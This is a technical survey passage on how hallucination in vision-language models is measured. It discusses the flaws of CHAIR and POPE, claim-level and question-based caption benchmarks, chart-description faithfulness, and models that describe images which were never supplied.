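CHAIR scores depend heavily on the wording of the request. In *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Du and colleagues (2023) asked LLaVA, an early VLM, to "generate a short caption of the image", and 32.7% of its captions contained an invented object. When they asked it to "provide a brief description of the given image", 62.7% did, and CHAIRi rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

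They proposed asking about objects directly. Their benchmark, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), has questions such as "Is there a cup in the image?" for 500 COCO images. Each image gets three questions about objects that are present and three about absent ones. POPE has three ways of choosing the absent objects:

- **Random:** any absent object, such as a giraffe for the kitchen photograph.
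- **Popular:** the absent objects that are most common in the dataset, such as a person.
- **Adversarial:** the absent objects that most often appear together with those in the picture, such as a microwave.

The main score is F1, which combines precision $P$, the share of "yes" answers that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of present objects that the model confirms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

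Half the questions are about present objects, so a model that always answers "yes" has a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 66.7%. LLaVA answered "yes" to 99% of the adversarial questions and had an F1 of 67.0%. InstructBLIP, the best of the five models in the study, scored 89.3% on random, 83.5% on popular and 78.5% on adversarial questions. The drop suggests that its answers depended on what such scenes usually contain as well as on the picture.

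Li and colleagues argue that POPE is more stable than CHAIR. LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7 and 68.7 across four wordings of the question, while CHAIRi ranged from 10.5% to 18.8% across four wordings of the caption request. But LLaVA's F1 was close to the score for always answering "yes", so it could hardly have varied much. A model that distinguished present from absent objects would have been a better test.

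### Why answering questions differs from describing

A POPE question names the object, so the model only has to check whether it is in the picture. In an open description, the model generates the object names itself, and its language prior can lead it to mention a microwave that isn't there, even if it would answer "no" when asked whether the picture contains one.

Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), in *THRONE*, give examples of both mismatches. When asked about a photograph of a fruit stall, a model correctly said there were no apples or oranges, but its description of the same photograph included both. LLaVA-1.5 described another scene without mentioning a traffic light, then answered "yes" when asked whether there was one. The models they tested that made fewer errors on yes/no questions often made more errors in descriptions.

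Li and colleagues found that the early model MiniGPT-4's captions largely agreed with its answers, mentioning only 5 of the 1,445 objects that it said were absent when asked. However, most absent objects would never appear in a caption anyway, so a low number is to be expected. *CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) used a more informative test, which starts with the objects that a model has invented. When LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B were asked separately about each object they had invented, they said that 44% to 62% of them were absent. A good POPE score is therefore weak evidence that a model's descriptions are faithful.

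POPE also includes questions about only three absent objects per image, out of more than 70 in most cases. Kaul and colleagues found that this small sample greatly underestimates how many absent objects a model would wrongly identify as present.

### Wrong labels and misread answers in POPE

POPE takes its answer key from COCO's annotations, some of which are wrong. For *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) had two people recheck all 500 images. Of the questions with the answer "yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous. One image, for example, showed a scooter labelled as a motorcycle. Only 1.7% of the "no" labels were wrong, typically because the original annotators had missed something small, such as a person in the background.

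Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous questions changed the ranking of 17 models. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth place, and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The 26B model answers "yes" more often than most, so the wrong "yes" labels had raised its score. The best average F1 on the corrected questions was 94.2, and many models were right more than 90% of the time on both present and absent objects, which leaves little room to distinguish newer models.

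The method of reading a model's answers can change its F1 score. Jayakumar and Thilak (2026), in *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, examined a rule that compares the model's scores for two tokens, "yes" and "no". LLaVA-1.5-7B's vocabulary has several versions of each word, and in all 9,000 answers the model wrote the capitalised version with a space in front, which the rule does not check. On adversarial questions, the rule counted 924 of the model's 1,644 "No" answers as "yes" and gave an F1 of 76.1. Reading the tokens the model wrote gave 82.2.

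The 6.1-point difference exceeds the improvement that five of six papers on reducing hallucination reported for this model on adversarial questions. None of the six describes its method for reading the answers, so it is unclear whether the problem affected their results. Gains of one or two points on POPE mean little without that information.

### Where CHAIR miscounts

CHAIR's word matching ignores context. If a caption describes an "orange kettle", CHAIR counts an orange, the fruit. Kaul and colleagues found that it counts "toilet seat" as a chair. *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a caption that calls an empty park a great place for people to enjoy the afternoon. CHAIR counts the people as invented, although the caption doesn't claim that any are there. It even counts a dog when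 a caption correctly says there is "no dog".

These mistakes affect newer models more. Wang and Lai attribute 127 of the 440 hallucinations that CHAIR counted in 500 Qwen3-VL-8B captions to colour words, verb forms such as "seated", and negations. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, which writes shorter captions, only 9 of 431 were miscounts of this kind.

Gaps in the annotations also cause false alarms. *Language Bias in LVLMs* (2026) notes that CHAIR penalises a correctly named object if it is missing from the reference list. CHAIR also misses some errors. Its closed vocabulary means it cannot detect an invented kettle, because COCO has no kettle category, and it does not check attributes or relations. Judging captions claim by claim, the subject of the next section, covers these errors too.

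CHAIR also doesn't penalise a model for saying too little. Kaul and colleagues point out that a model could mention one correct object in one image, write "A natural scene" for every other image, and get a perfect score. Researchers therefore often report coverage as well. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), for example, gives object recall, F1 and average caption length alongside both CHAIR ratios.

### The effect of caption length

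CHAIRs rises with the number of objects in a caption, even if the model is equally reliable on each one, because every mention is another chance of error. If each mention has a 5% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, the chance of at least one error is 14% with 3 mentions and 54% with 15. The expected CHAIRi is 5% in both cases. Real errors are not independent, and later objects are often harder to get right, so CHAIRi can also rise with length.

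Rohrbach and colleagues found no clear effect of caption length in 2018, but their models' captions were all about nine words long. VLM captions vary far more in length. When Li and colleagues asked InstructBLIP for short captions, it averaged 8.5 words and invented objects in only 3.7% of captions. *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026) reports a CHAIRs of 59.1% for the same model family under one prompt and 45.1% under another. The 3.7% figure would make InstructBLIP look excellent and the 2026 figures would make it look very poor, although the prompts and test images differed too.

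CHAIRs values from different papers are comparable only if the prompt and the maximum caption length match. *SAGE* (2026) averages results from captions of up to 256 and up to 512 tokens, while other papers use a single limit.

### ALOHa and other repairs

ALOHa, from Petryk and colleagues, replaces CHAIR's fixed object list with a language model, which extracts the visible objects from the caption and the reference captions, along with attributes such as "red" in "red kettle". An object detector adds the objects it finds in the image to the reference objects. A second model turns each phrase into a vector, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar vectors. An algorithm then pairs the caption's objects one to one with reference objects so that the total similarity is as high as possible.

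Suppose the caption mentions a red kettle, a cup and a microwave. The kettle and the cup have nearly exact matches, with similarities close to 1. The microwave may be paired with the stove at 0.5 (a made-up figure). Each object's similarity is its score, and the caption's score is the lowest of these, 0.5. Taking the minimum prevents several correct objects from offsetting an invented one.

ALOHa doesn't penalise objects that a caption marks as uncertain. It ignores the microwave in "there may be a microwave", for example, whereas the SHEEP guidelines treat such a claim as if it were unhedged. The two approaches would therefore give different scores to a model that hedges a lot.

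Petryk and colleagues tested how often each metric identifies the hallucinated object in a caption that contains one. The first row of the table uses 400 captions that experts checked. The other two rows use captions in which the researchers replaced a correct object with a wrong one.

| Test captions | CHAIR | ALOHa |
|---|---|---|
| HAT, checked by experts | 6.7% | 20.3% |
| nocaps-FOIL, includes objects outside COCO's list | 14.4% | 45.2% |
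| FOIL, COCO objects only | 79.0% | 40.0% |

ALOHa does better than CHAIR on varied captions, but it still detects a wrong object in only a fifth of the faulty HAT captions, partly because HAT includes wrong verbs and relations, which neither metric covers. CHAIR does better on FOIL because its list includes all the inserted objects. For deciding only whether a caption contains an error, a version of CLIPScore that also uses reference captions did as well as ALOHa on HAT and better on nocaps-FOIL.

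ALOHa still needs good references. If they omit a cup that is in the picture, ALOHa must match a caption's correct mention of it to an unrelated object or leave it unmatched. *OVFact* (2025) identifies these forced pairings as a weakness, especially when there are no human annotations.

THRONE, a benchmark from Kaul and colleagues, also uses a fixed list of objects, but it replaces CHAIR's word matching with several language models. The models judge, for each type of object, whether the description implies that it is in the image, and a judgement counts only if they all agree. They can recognise that "an inviting sight for shoppers" doesn't imply that people are in the picture. In a comparison with human judgements, THRONE's error rate was half of CHAIR's, but the method still depends on complete object labels.

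### Scores of recent models

Wang and Lai applied CHAIR to detailed descriptions of 500 COCO images. The table gives their results, and its "corrected" columns leave out colour words, verb forms and negations. Coverage here counts only COCO objects.

| Model | Tokens per caption | CHAIRs | CHAIRs, corrected | CHAIRi | CHAIRi, corrected | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 118 | 50.0% | 49.4% | 14.0% | 13.7% | 80.1% |
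| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 188 | 34.4% | 26.6% | 7.6% | 6.1% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 402 | 57.8% | 46.0% | 9.5% | 7.2% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 437 | 58.0% | 46.4% | 11.0% | 8.6% | 79.5% |

Qwen3-VL-8B has a worse official CHAIRs score than LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model from 2023. After the correction, its score is slightly better, even though its captions are more than three times as long. Its CHAIRi score is lower, and therefore better, with or without the correction. Even the corrected scores may be too high, because they still count objects that are in the picture but missing from the annotations as errors.

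CHAIRi also depends on caption length, because it counts repeated mentions. A long caption that mentions the same correctly identified stove several times gets a lower CHAIRi, even if it invents just as many objects. If each type of object counts only once per caption, Wang and Lai's totals give corrected rates of about 21% for Qwen3-VL-8B and 26% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, a much smaller relative difference than the one between 7.2% and 13.7%. Chen and colleagues also counted only first mentions, in captions of 5,000 COCO images, and excluded the word "orange". Their labels give 20.8% and 25.1% for the same two models, and 15.1% for the small Gemma-4-E4B.

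The coverage column also understates what longer captions add. Qwen3-VL-8B writes far more than LLaVA-1.5-7B but mentions slightly fewer of the COCO objects. On AMBER, a benchmark with its own images and object list, Qwen3-VL-8B covered 74.5% of the reference objects and LLaVA-1.5-7B covered 51.7%. The share of mentions that were invented was nearly the same, at 7.6% for Qwen and 7.7% for LLaVA, but 60.1% of Qwen's captions contained at least one invented object, compared with 36.0% of LLaVA's. The caption-level ratio therefore makes the newer model look much worse on this benchmark, even though it describes much more of the picture at about the same error rate per mention.

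## Judging long descriptions claim by claim

Claim-level evaluation can catch the wrong colours and numbers that CHAIR misses. A language model splits the caption into claims, and a judge model checks each one against the image or a reference caption. Precision is the share of claims that pass, and most benchmarks report it alongside a measure of coverage.

### Scoring a kitchen caption

Suppose a model describes the kitchen photograph as "a red kettle on a stove, two white cups and a microwave", and the reference lists six facts.

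| Statement | In the reference | In the caption |
|---|---|---|
| A kettle is on the stove | yes | yes |
| The kettle is red | yes | yes |
| There are two cups | yes | yes |
| The cups are white | yes | yes |
| The cups are next to the stove | yes | no |
| One cup has the word TEA on it | yes | no |
| There is a microwave | no | yes |

The caption contains five claims, four of them correct, so its precision is 80%. It includes four of the six reference facts, so its coverage is 67%. The more cautious caption "a red kettle on a stove" contains two claims, both correct, so its precision is 100% but its coverage is only 33%. If we combine the two scores into an F1, as POPE does with precision and recall, the longer caption gets 0.73 despite the invented microwave, and the cautious one gets 0.50.

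The scores also depend on how the language model splits the caption into claims. If it lists "there are cups" as a separate claim, five of six claims are correct and precision rises to 83%, although the caption hasn't changed.

Some methods check claims directly against the image. Roy, Leiter and Eger (2026), in *VISEXMEM*, first run a detector that marks the regions relevant to each claim. A VLM then receives the claim, the regions and the full image, and the program reads off the log-probabilities $s^Y$ and $s^N$ of the answers "yes" and "no". The support for the claim is

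$$q = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s^Y - s^N)}}$$

and the caption's score is the average of $q$ over its claims. This is a graded form of precision. It contains no measure of coverage, so "a red kettle on a stove" could score close to 1.

Splitting a text into parts seems to make judge models more accurate. When Roy and colleagues asked untuned models to split a text and verify each part instead of judging it as a whole, the models' average score over eight benchmarks rose by 3.6 to 5.1 points. Several of these benchmarks compare short prompts with generated images, so the gain may differ for long captions of photographs.

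People don't fully agree on claims either. Annotators rated 8,735 claims about 600 images for the same study. On a shared set of 30 images, the seven annotators' agreement on individual claims had a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A judge model is unlikely to match human ratings much better than people match each other.

### Checklists of annotated facts

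Checking against a list of facts takes less computation, because the judge needs only text. *What Is a Good Caption?* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) presents CAPability, a benchmark of nearly 11,000 images and videos that covers 12 aspects of a description, such as colour, number, visible text and camera angle. Listing everything in a picture is impractical, so each picture has one annotated element, chosen at random if there are several candidates, and scores are averaged over about 1,000 pictures per aspect. GPT-4 Turbo checks the caption and classifies the element as described correctly, described wrongly or left out. Precision is the share of mentioned elements that are described correctly, and recall is the share of all elements that are described correctly.

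The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones have replaced them. GPT-4o had a precision of 88.0% and a recall of 64.7% on object colours, and 67.4% and 30.0% on object counts. Liu and colleagues also turned the annotations into direct questions. Of the counts that GPT-4o gave correctly when asked, 55% were missing or wrong in its captions, as were 27% of the colours. They call this "know but cannot tell". Coverage is therefore low partly because models leave out details they can identify, and a better vision encoder alone would not fix that.

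CAPEval has fewer images and much longer lists. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *CAPEval*, collected 300 images with human-written captions, which annotators broke down into about 50 checklist items per image. A text-only judge, Qwen2.5-72B, labels each item as correct in the caption, wrong or not mentioned. With $r$, $w$ and $u$ as the numbers of right, wrong and unmentioned items,

$$C = \frac{r+w}{r+w+u} \qquad P = \frac{r}{r+w}$$

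These definitions differ from the ones in the kitchen example. With the six reference facts as the checklist, the five-claim caption has 67% coverage. Its precision is 100% because no checklist item is about a microwave. A "blue kettle" would count towards coverage just as much as a red one.

Of the 14 models, Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest coverage (80.2%), with 82.5% precision. Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest precision (86.1%), with 68.5% coverage.

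To find out which score matters more, Liu and colleagues trained VLMs and image generators on captions from ten of the models. The VLMs did better on benchmarks when the captions had high coverage, while the generators followed prompts better when the captions had high precision. The evidence for the second result is stronger (p below 0.001 for both generators, compared with 0.026 and 0.047 for coverage in the two VLMs). Both results come from a small sample of ten captioners from four model families.

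### Answering questions from the caption alone

A second family of benchmarks tests whether a caption can replace the picture. A text-only model answers multiple-choice questions about the image using only the caption. For the question "What is printed on one of the cups?", the five-claim kitchen caption has no relevant information. A caption with the word SEA would lead the model to a wrong answer.

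*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 33,027 such questions about 657 images, or about 50 per image. The images are everyday photographs, documents, shopping pages and scenes for robots. OpenAI models generated the questions, and a filter removed those that a language model could answer without the picture. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Except on yes/no questions, the reader can also choose "cannot answer from the caption", which scores $1/K + 0.05$ for a question with $K$ options. With four options this is 0.30, slightly more than the 0.25 that guessing would earn on average, so a caption loses fewer points for omitting a detail than for getting it wrong.

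When asked to describe each image in detail, GPT-5 scored 90.3, compared with 87.0 for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, 79.0 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 66.0 for LLaVA-OneVision-7B. GPT-5 answered close to 98% of questions correctly when it worked from the images themselves. Claude and LLaVA-OneVision were 1.1 points apart with the images but 17.2 points apart with their own captions, so accuracy on questions about images is a poor guide to how well a model describes them.

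Longer captions helped only up to a point. Scores rose by about 34 points between very short captions, which averaged 21 words, and ordinary detailed ones of 317 words. Another 154 words added 0.35 points. Giving the models a list of aspects to cover usually made the captions worse. GPT-5's score on documents fell from 90.8 to 72.4, and in one example from Yang and colleagues, it filled in the list like a form instead of describing the image.

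*CapProbe* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses more questions and ties each one to a region of the image. It divides 346 images into 1,868 regions, including backgrounds such as walls and sky, and has 25,650 questions, about 74 per image. The questions cover ten categories, including attributes, position, count, visible text and camera view. The reader may answer "not mentioned", which counts as incorrect in the overall score. The table shows six of the 13 models.

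| Model | Tokens per caption | Questions answered | Correct when answered | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 561 | 73.7% | 93.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 433 | 67.7% | 93.2% | 63.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 401 | 60.4% | 93.0% | 56.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 349 | 58.3% | 93.4% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 222 | 50.5% | 93.9% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 173 | 36.4% | 94.5% | 34.4% |

GPT-4o's captions are like the cautious kitchen caption. The model is the most accurate when the reader commits to an answer, but the worst overall. The models differ by less than two points in the fourth column, so their ranking depends almost entirely on how many questions their captions address. An invented microwave affects the fourth column only if a question involves the microwave, so the column doesn't measure precision.

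The overall scores depend heavily on which language model reads the captions. Gemini-3.1-Pro's captions scored 68.7% with the default reader, Qwen3-32B, but 43.3% with the smaller Qwen3-8B and 78.2% with Llama-3.1-8B. Huang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to how readily each reader answers "not mentioned". The top three captioning models stayed in the same order with all three readers, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the percentages.

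Gemini-3.1-Pro also wrote the region descriptions behind the questions, and it generated the questions together with GPT-5.5. This may have helped Gemini, since the questions could reflect the details it tends to mention, but helping to generate them evidently didn't help GPT-5.5 much.

### Drawing the picture again from the caption

A third approach gives the caption to an image generator and compares the new picture with the original. Comparing pixels wouldn't help, because a faithful caption doesn't specify exactly where each object is. One older method compares CLIP's vectors for the two pictures, but current models score nearly the same on it. In *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), six VLMs all scored between 91.5 and 93.5.

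In their own method, Qwen-Image regenerates each picture from its caption, and a VLM, Qwen3-VL-8B, answers questions about the result, with about 15 questions for each of roughly 7,000 images. The VLM answered 69.0% correctly with the original images, 64.3% with pictures regenerated from Qwen3-VL-32B's captions, and 50.5% with pictures regenerated from captions by the 2014 network of Vinyals and colleagues.

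Some of the questions can be answered with little help from the picture. On commonsense questions, the 2014 captions scored 79.5% and the original images only 86.1%. Questions about visible text are a better test, with scores of 37.6% for the 2014 captions, 65.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B and 75.4% for the original images.

One basic weakness of the method is that the generator has to fill the whole frame. Given "a red kettle on a stove", it must draw something on the counter, and if it happens to draw the two white cups from the original image, the caption gets credit for a detail it left out. Scores also depend on the judge. Qwen3-VL-32B led the much older BLIP by 13.4 points when Qwen3-VL-8B answered the questions, but by 4.9 points when the weaker Qwen2.5-VL-3B did. Tang and colleagues present the score as a complement to human evaluation.

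### Charts and wrong values

A reader can look up or ask for a value that a chart description leaves out, but if the description reports a fall of 24% as 42%, the reader has no reason to check and may base a decision on the wrong number. Misreading a value can also lead to other errors. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *ChartFI*, observe that a model that misjudges the height of a bar can go on to report the wrong maximum, comparison or trend.

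The benchmark has 896 charts from scientific papers, mostly in computer science, with reference descriptions averaging 241 words. The faithfulness score is the share of a description's statements that Gemini-3.1-Pro, given the chart, judges to be free of error. Coverage is an F1 score for matches between the statements in the description and those in the reference.

| Model | Faithfulness | Coverage |
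|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.950 | 0.336 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.947 | 0.315 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.871 | 0.304 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.859 | 0.290 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 0.813 | 0.246 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.735 | 0.254 |

At a score of 0.95, a description with 20 statements still contains one error on average. The score gives every error the same weight, so a slightly wrong decimal counts as much as a reversed trend, which is far more harmful.

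Wang and colleagues also tested whether splitting helps, using 16 descriptions with 938 points to verify. Showing the judge the chart and the unsplit description worked best, with an F1 of 0.91 and a recall of 0.88. Splitting the description and checking each part with generated code lowered recall to 0.73. One cause was that splitting dropped qualifiers. For example, "significantly increase" became "increases", so the check missed that the increase was actually small. Roy and colleagues, by contrast, found that splitting helped. Splitting probably works better for claims that make sense by themselves, such as "the kettle is red", than for sentences that depend on degrees and comparisons.

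### How far to trust references and judges

As with CHAIR and ALOHa, an incomplete reference makes true details look like errors. If the kitchen reference didn't give the cups' color, a judge that checks claims only against this reference would reject "the cups are white", and the five-claim caption's precision would fall from 80% to 60%. ChartFI's coverage score has the same problem, because a true statement with no match in the reference lowers the F1. CAPEval avoids the problem by ignoring everything outside the checklist, so it also misses invented details.

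The style of the reference also affects coverage scores. Wang and colleagues built their references with GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.0-Pro, then obtained usable descriptions of 43 charts from the people who had made them. Scores fell when these descriptions replaced the original references. The chart makers wrote more about axes and layout, which suited the Qwen3.5 models, while the machine-assisted references contained more of the statistics and trends that GPT-5.4 and Claude tend to include.

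A judge that receives the image doesn't need a reference, but it can misread the image. In the ChartFI test, the best method missed 12% of the errors, and Wang and colleagues identified the judge's misreadings of the chart as one cause. A judge may also miss the same details that the captioner got wrong, particularly if both models come from the same family, as one judge and several captioners did in the audit by Oh and colleagues.

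Repeating the evaluation doesn't reveal such errors, because a judge can make the same mistake each time. When Liu and colleagues scored the same captions five times for CAPability, precision and recall varied by only about one point.

Huang and colleagues warn that judges asked for an overall mark tend to favour longer or more fluent text, which is one reason they use questions with fixed answers. ChartFI offers indirect evidence that judge models share preferences. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1-Pro rated how well 80 descriptions used knowledge of the subject. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.91 with each other, but only 0.78 (GPT) and 0.86 (Gemini) with human experts' ratings. Agreement between two judge models is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

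Human checks of these benchmarks differ in what they examine.

| Benchmark | What people checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CAPability | The annotations | Over 97% accurate |
| CAPEval | The reference captions and checklist items | A second annotator reviewed all of them |
| CaptionQA | A sample of 50 finished questions per domain | 95% to 100% correct |
| CapProbe | All 26,062 draft questions | 25,650 kept, some after edits |
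| ChartFI | The quality of 80 generated descriptions | Rank correlation with the scores: 0.81 for faithfulness, 0.79 for coverage |
| Reconstruction | Images, during selection | Agreement with human ratings of captions not yet measured |

Of the checks in the table, only ChartFI's compares a benchmark's scores with human ratings of the same descriptions. Its correlations are close to those between pairs of experts (0.86 and 0.80), though the expert figures come from only 12 descriptions. The other checks show that the questions or lists are mostly correct, but a caption could answer every question and still be tedious, badly organised or full of invented details that no question covers.

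### Why two benchmarks rank the same models differently

GPT-5.5 and Qwen3-VL-32B rank in opposite orders on CAPEval and CapProbe, for both coverage and accuracy. On CAPEval, GPT-5.5 has higher coverage (72.8% against 68.5%) but lower precision (79.0% against 86.1%). On CapProbe, the reader can answer fewer questions from GPT-5.5's captions than from Qwen's (50.5% against 60.4%), but the answers it does give are slightly more accurate.

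Part of the reversal comes from how CAPEval measures coverage, which includes items that the caption gets wrong. Multiplying coverage by precision gives the share of all items that the caption describes correctly, which is about 59% for Qwen and 58% for GPT-5.5. By this measure Qwen leads on both benchmarks, by 1 point on CAPEval and 9 on CapProbe.

The content of the tests probably explains the rest. CAPEval has items on interfaces, brands and landmarks, and GPT-5.5's coverage of text and interfaces was 77.6%, compared with 66.2% for Qwen. CapProbe has about 14 questions on every region, including the background, which favours long captions that describe minor details. GPT-5.5's captions there were just over half as long as Qwen's.

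The way omissions are scored can also change a ranking. Suppose one caption leads to 60 correct answers and 40 omissions on 100 four-option questions, while another leads to 65 correct answers and 35 wrong ones. Under CaptionQA's rule, the first caption scores 72 and the second 65. Under CapProbe's overall accuracy, they score 60 and 65, so the second ranks higher.

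## Testing whether the text depends on the image at all

The benchmarks in the last two sections score what a model writes when it has the image, so a high score doesn't show that the text depends on it. The basic test is to remove or replace the image, ask again, and compare the answers.

If a model calls the kettle red both with and without the kitchen photograph, its answer with the photograph may have been a guess, or a correct reading that happens to match the guess. Replacing the photograph with one that shows a green kettle distinguishes the two cases. When there is no photograph, the model should say that the image is missing.

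### Phantom-0

Many models give no indication that an image is missing. *Mirage*, a 2026 Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, defines the mirage effect as describing an image that nobody supplied, without showing doubt or noting that the description is hypothetical. The study distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, where a model adds false details to an input it did receive. A mirage answer can be correct if the guess is good.

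The Phantom-0 test set has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories from medicine, biology, everyday scenes, art, geography, technical drawings and other fields. Each question asks about an image, for example "What is the license plate number shown?", but no image comes with it. GPT-5 checked whether each model response mentioned a missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

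Averaged over the categories, the models described absent images more than 60% of the time. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025. The invented details were often specific. Gemini 3 Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. Asked to identify a celestial object, three models named Saturn, Mars and the Moon.

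In a separate experiment, Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe a medical image and give a final diagnosis, without supplying an image. They did this 200 times for each of five types of image, such as a chest X-ray or a skin mole. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common results, but diseases together outnumbered them, including melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. If a patient's upload fails, an answer like this could cause harm.

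It is less clear how far the bias extends. The prompt stated that one image was attached and required a diagnosis, and people who ask about a mole online are probably more worried than the average person with one, so the language prior alone could favour disease. On Phantom-0, however, GPT-5 reported no acute abnormality when asked about a chest X-ray that had not been provided.

### The mirage score

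Many benchmark questions turn out to be answerable without their images. Asadi and colleagues measure this with the mirage score:

$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

They tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on six benchmarks, three medical and three general, two of which use video. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, with the medical ones near the top.

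The mirage score doesn't subtract the accuracy expected from guessing, an omission that matters most for questions with few options. The tested version of the radiology benchmark VQA-RAD consists of 430 yes/no questions. A model that gets 75% of them right with images and guesses at random without them would have a mirage score of 67%. On MMMU-Pro, which has four options per question, GPT-5.1's score is 63%. Subtracting the 25% expected by chance from its accuracies with and without images lowers the score to 45%.

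The table gives accuracies for three of the models on three benchmarks. MicroVQA covers microscopy, and MedXpertQA covers expert-level medical knowledge. The image-free accuracies come from published counts of correct answers. The last column is for the filtered versions of the benchmarks, which are explained below.

| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | With images, filtered benchmark |
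|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 71% | 15.4% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 71% | 22.1% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 47% | 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 41.1% |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 39.1% |
| MedXpertQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 63% | 67.1% |
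| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 73% | 68.2% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 55% | 72.8% |

In the counts reported by Asadi and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro gained more accuracy from images than it achieved without them on the two medical benchmarks. On MicroVQA, it got 32% without images, and adding them raised its accuracy by about 37 points. Yet Asadi and colleagues write that accuracy without images exceeded the gain from adding them in every case. All three models still do far better than chance without images, even on MMMU-Pro, whose developers had already removed questions that text-only models could answer.

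ReXVQA is a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Researchers took a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, which cannot process images, and trained it on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it scored higher than the frontier models in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Qwen2.5 came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have learned the test questions before this training.

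This shows that many of the answers can be inferred from the wording of the questions and options. It doesn't show that the frontier models relied on the same clues, since the small model had trained on 100,000 questions from the same source. The radiologists hadn't had that training either. A ReXVQA score is therefore poor evidence of skill at reading X-rays for any model that may have trained on the benchmark's questions.

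### Telling the model to guess

Benchmark developers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this with leaving the image out without comment. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks in the table when told to guess. Of the 30 subjects in MMMU-Pro, 23 had higher accuracy when the image was left out without comment, 5 had higher accuracy with the instruction to guess, and 2 were tied.

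They suggest that the instruction to guess switches the model to a more cautious way of answering, in which it reasons from what the question states. Otherwise, it describes a picture that would make one of the options correct, drawing on patterns in the dataset that its written reasoning never mentions. Consistent with this, Gemini 3 Pro, when tested without images, did better if the prompt named the benchmark.

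A simpler explanation is that the extra instruction makes the prompt less like the questions the model trained on. The instruction also required a written reason and conflicted with the system prompt, which said to answer from the image. The comparison covers only one model, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right. Either way, a benchmark that passes the guessing test may still contain many questions that models can answer without the image, so an image-free baseline should include runs with the original prompt.

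### Filtering benchmarks with B-Clean

Asadi and colleagues propose a remedy called B-Clean, which filters existing benchmarks. Every model in a comparison first answers all the questions without images. B-Clean removes any question that at least one model gets right, and the models then answer the rest with images. The filtering left 240 of 1,042 questions in MicroVQA, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA and 428 of 1,730 in MMMU-Pro. Afterward, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped ranks on MedXpertQA and MMMU-Pro.

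The method also removes good questions. If three models guessed independently and at random among five options, at least one would be right on $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%, of the questions. B-Clean would delete those questions even if their text contained no clues. Real models' guesses are correlated, so chance removes fewer questions than this, but it could still account for much of the 77% that B-Clean removed from MicroVQA.

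The remaining questions are also unusual because every model answered them wrongly from the text alone. GPT-5.1 got only 15.4% of the remaining MicroVQA questions right with images, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options. A model that sometimes relies on the text over the picture would do especially badly on such a set, so the fall from 61.5% exaggerates how little it gets from images in general. Asadi and colleagues recommend using B-Clean scores only to compare the models that took part in the filtering.

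### Questions that presuppose an image

A question such as "What is the license plate number shown?" implies that there is a picture, and a model may answer because it continues from that premise, as it would continue a story. Wording clearly has a large effect. When Asadi and colleagues added an instruction to base statements on "the visual evidence in the data", most models' mirage rates rose to between 90% and 100%. Models detected missing images more often in the companies' own chat interfaces than through the programming interface, but adding "Number of attachments: 1" removed that advantage.

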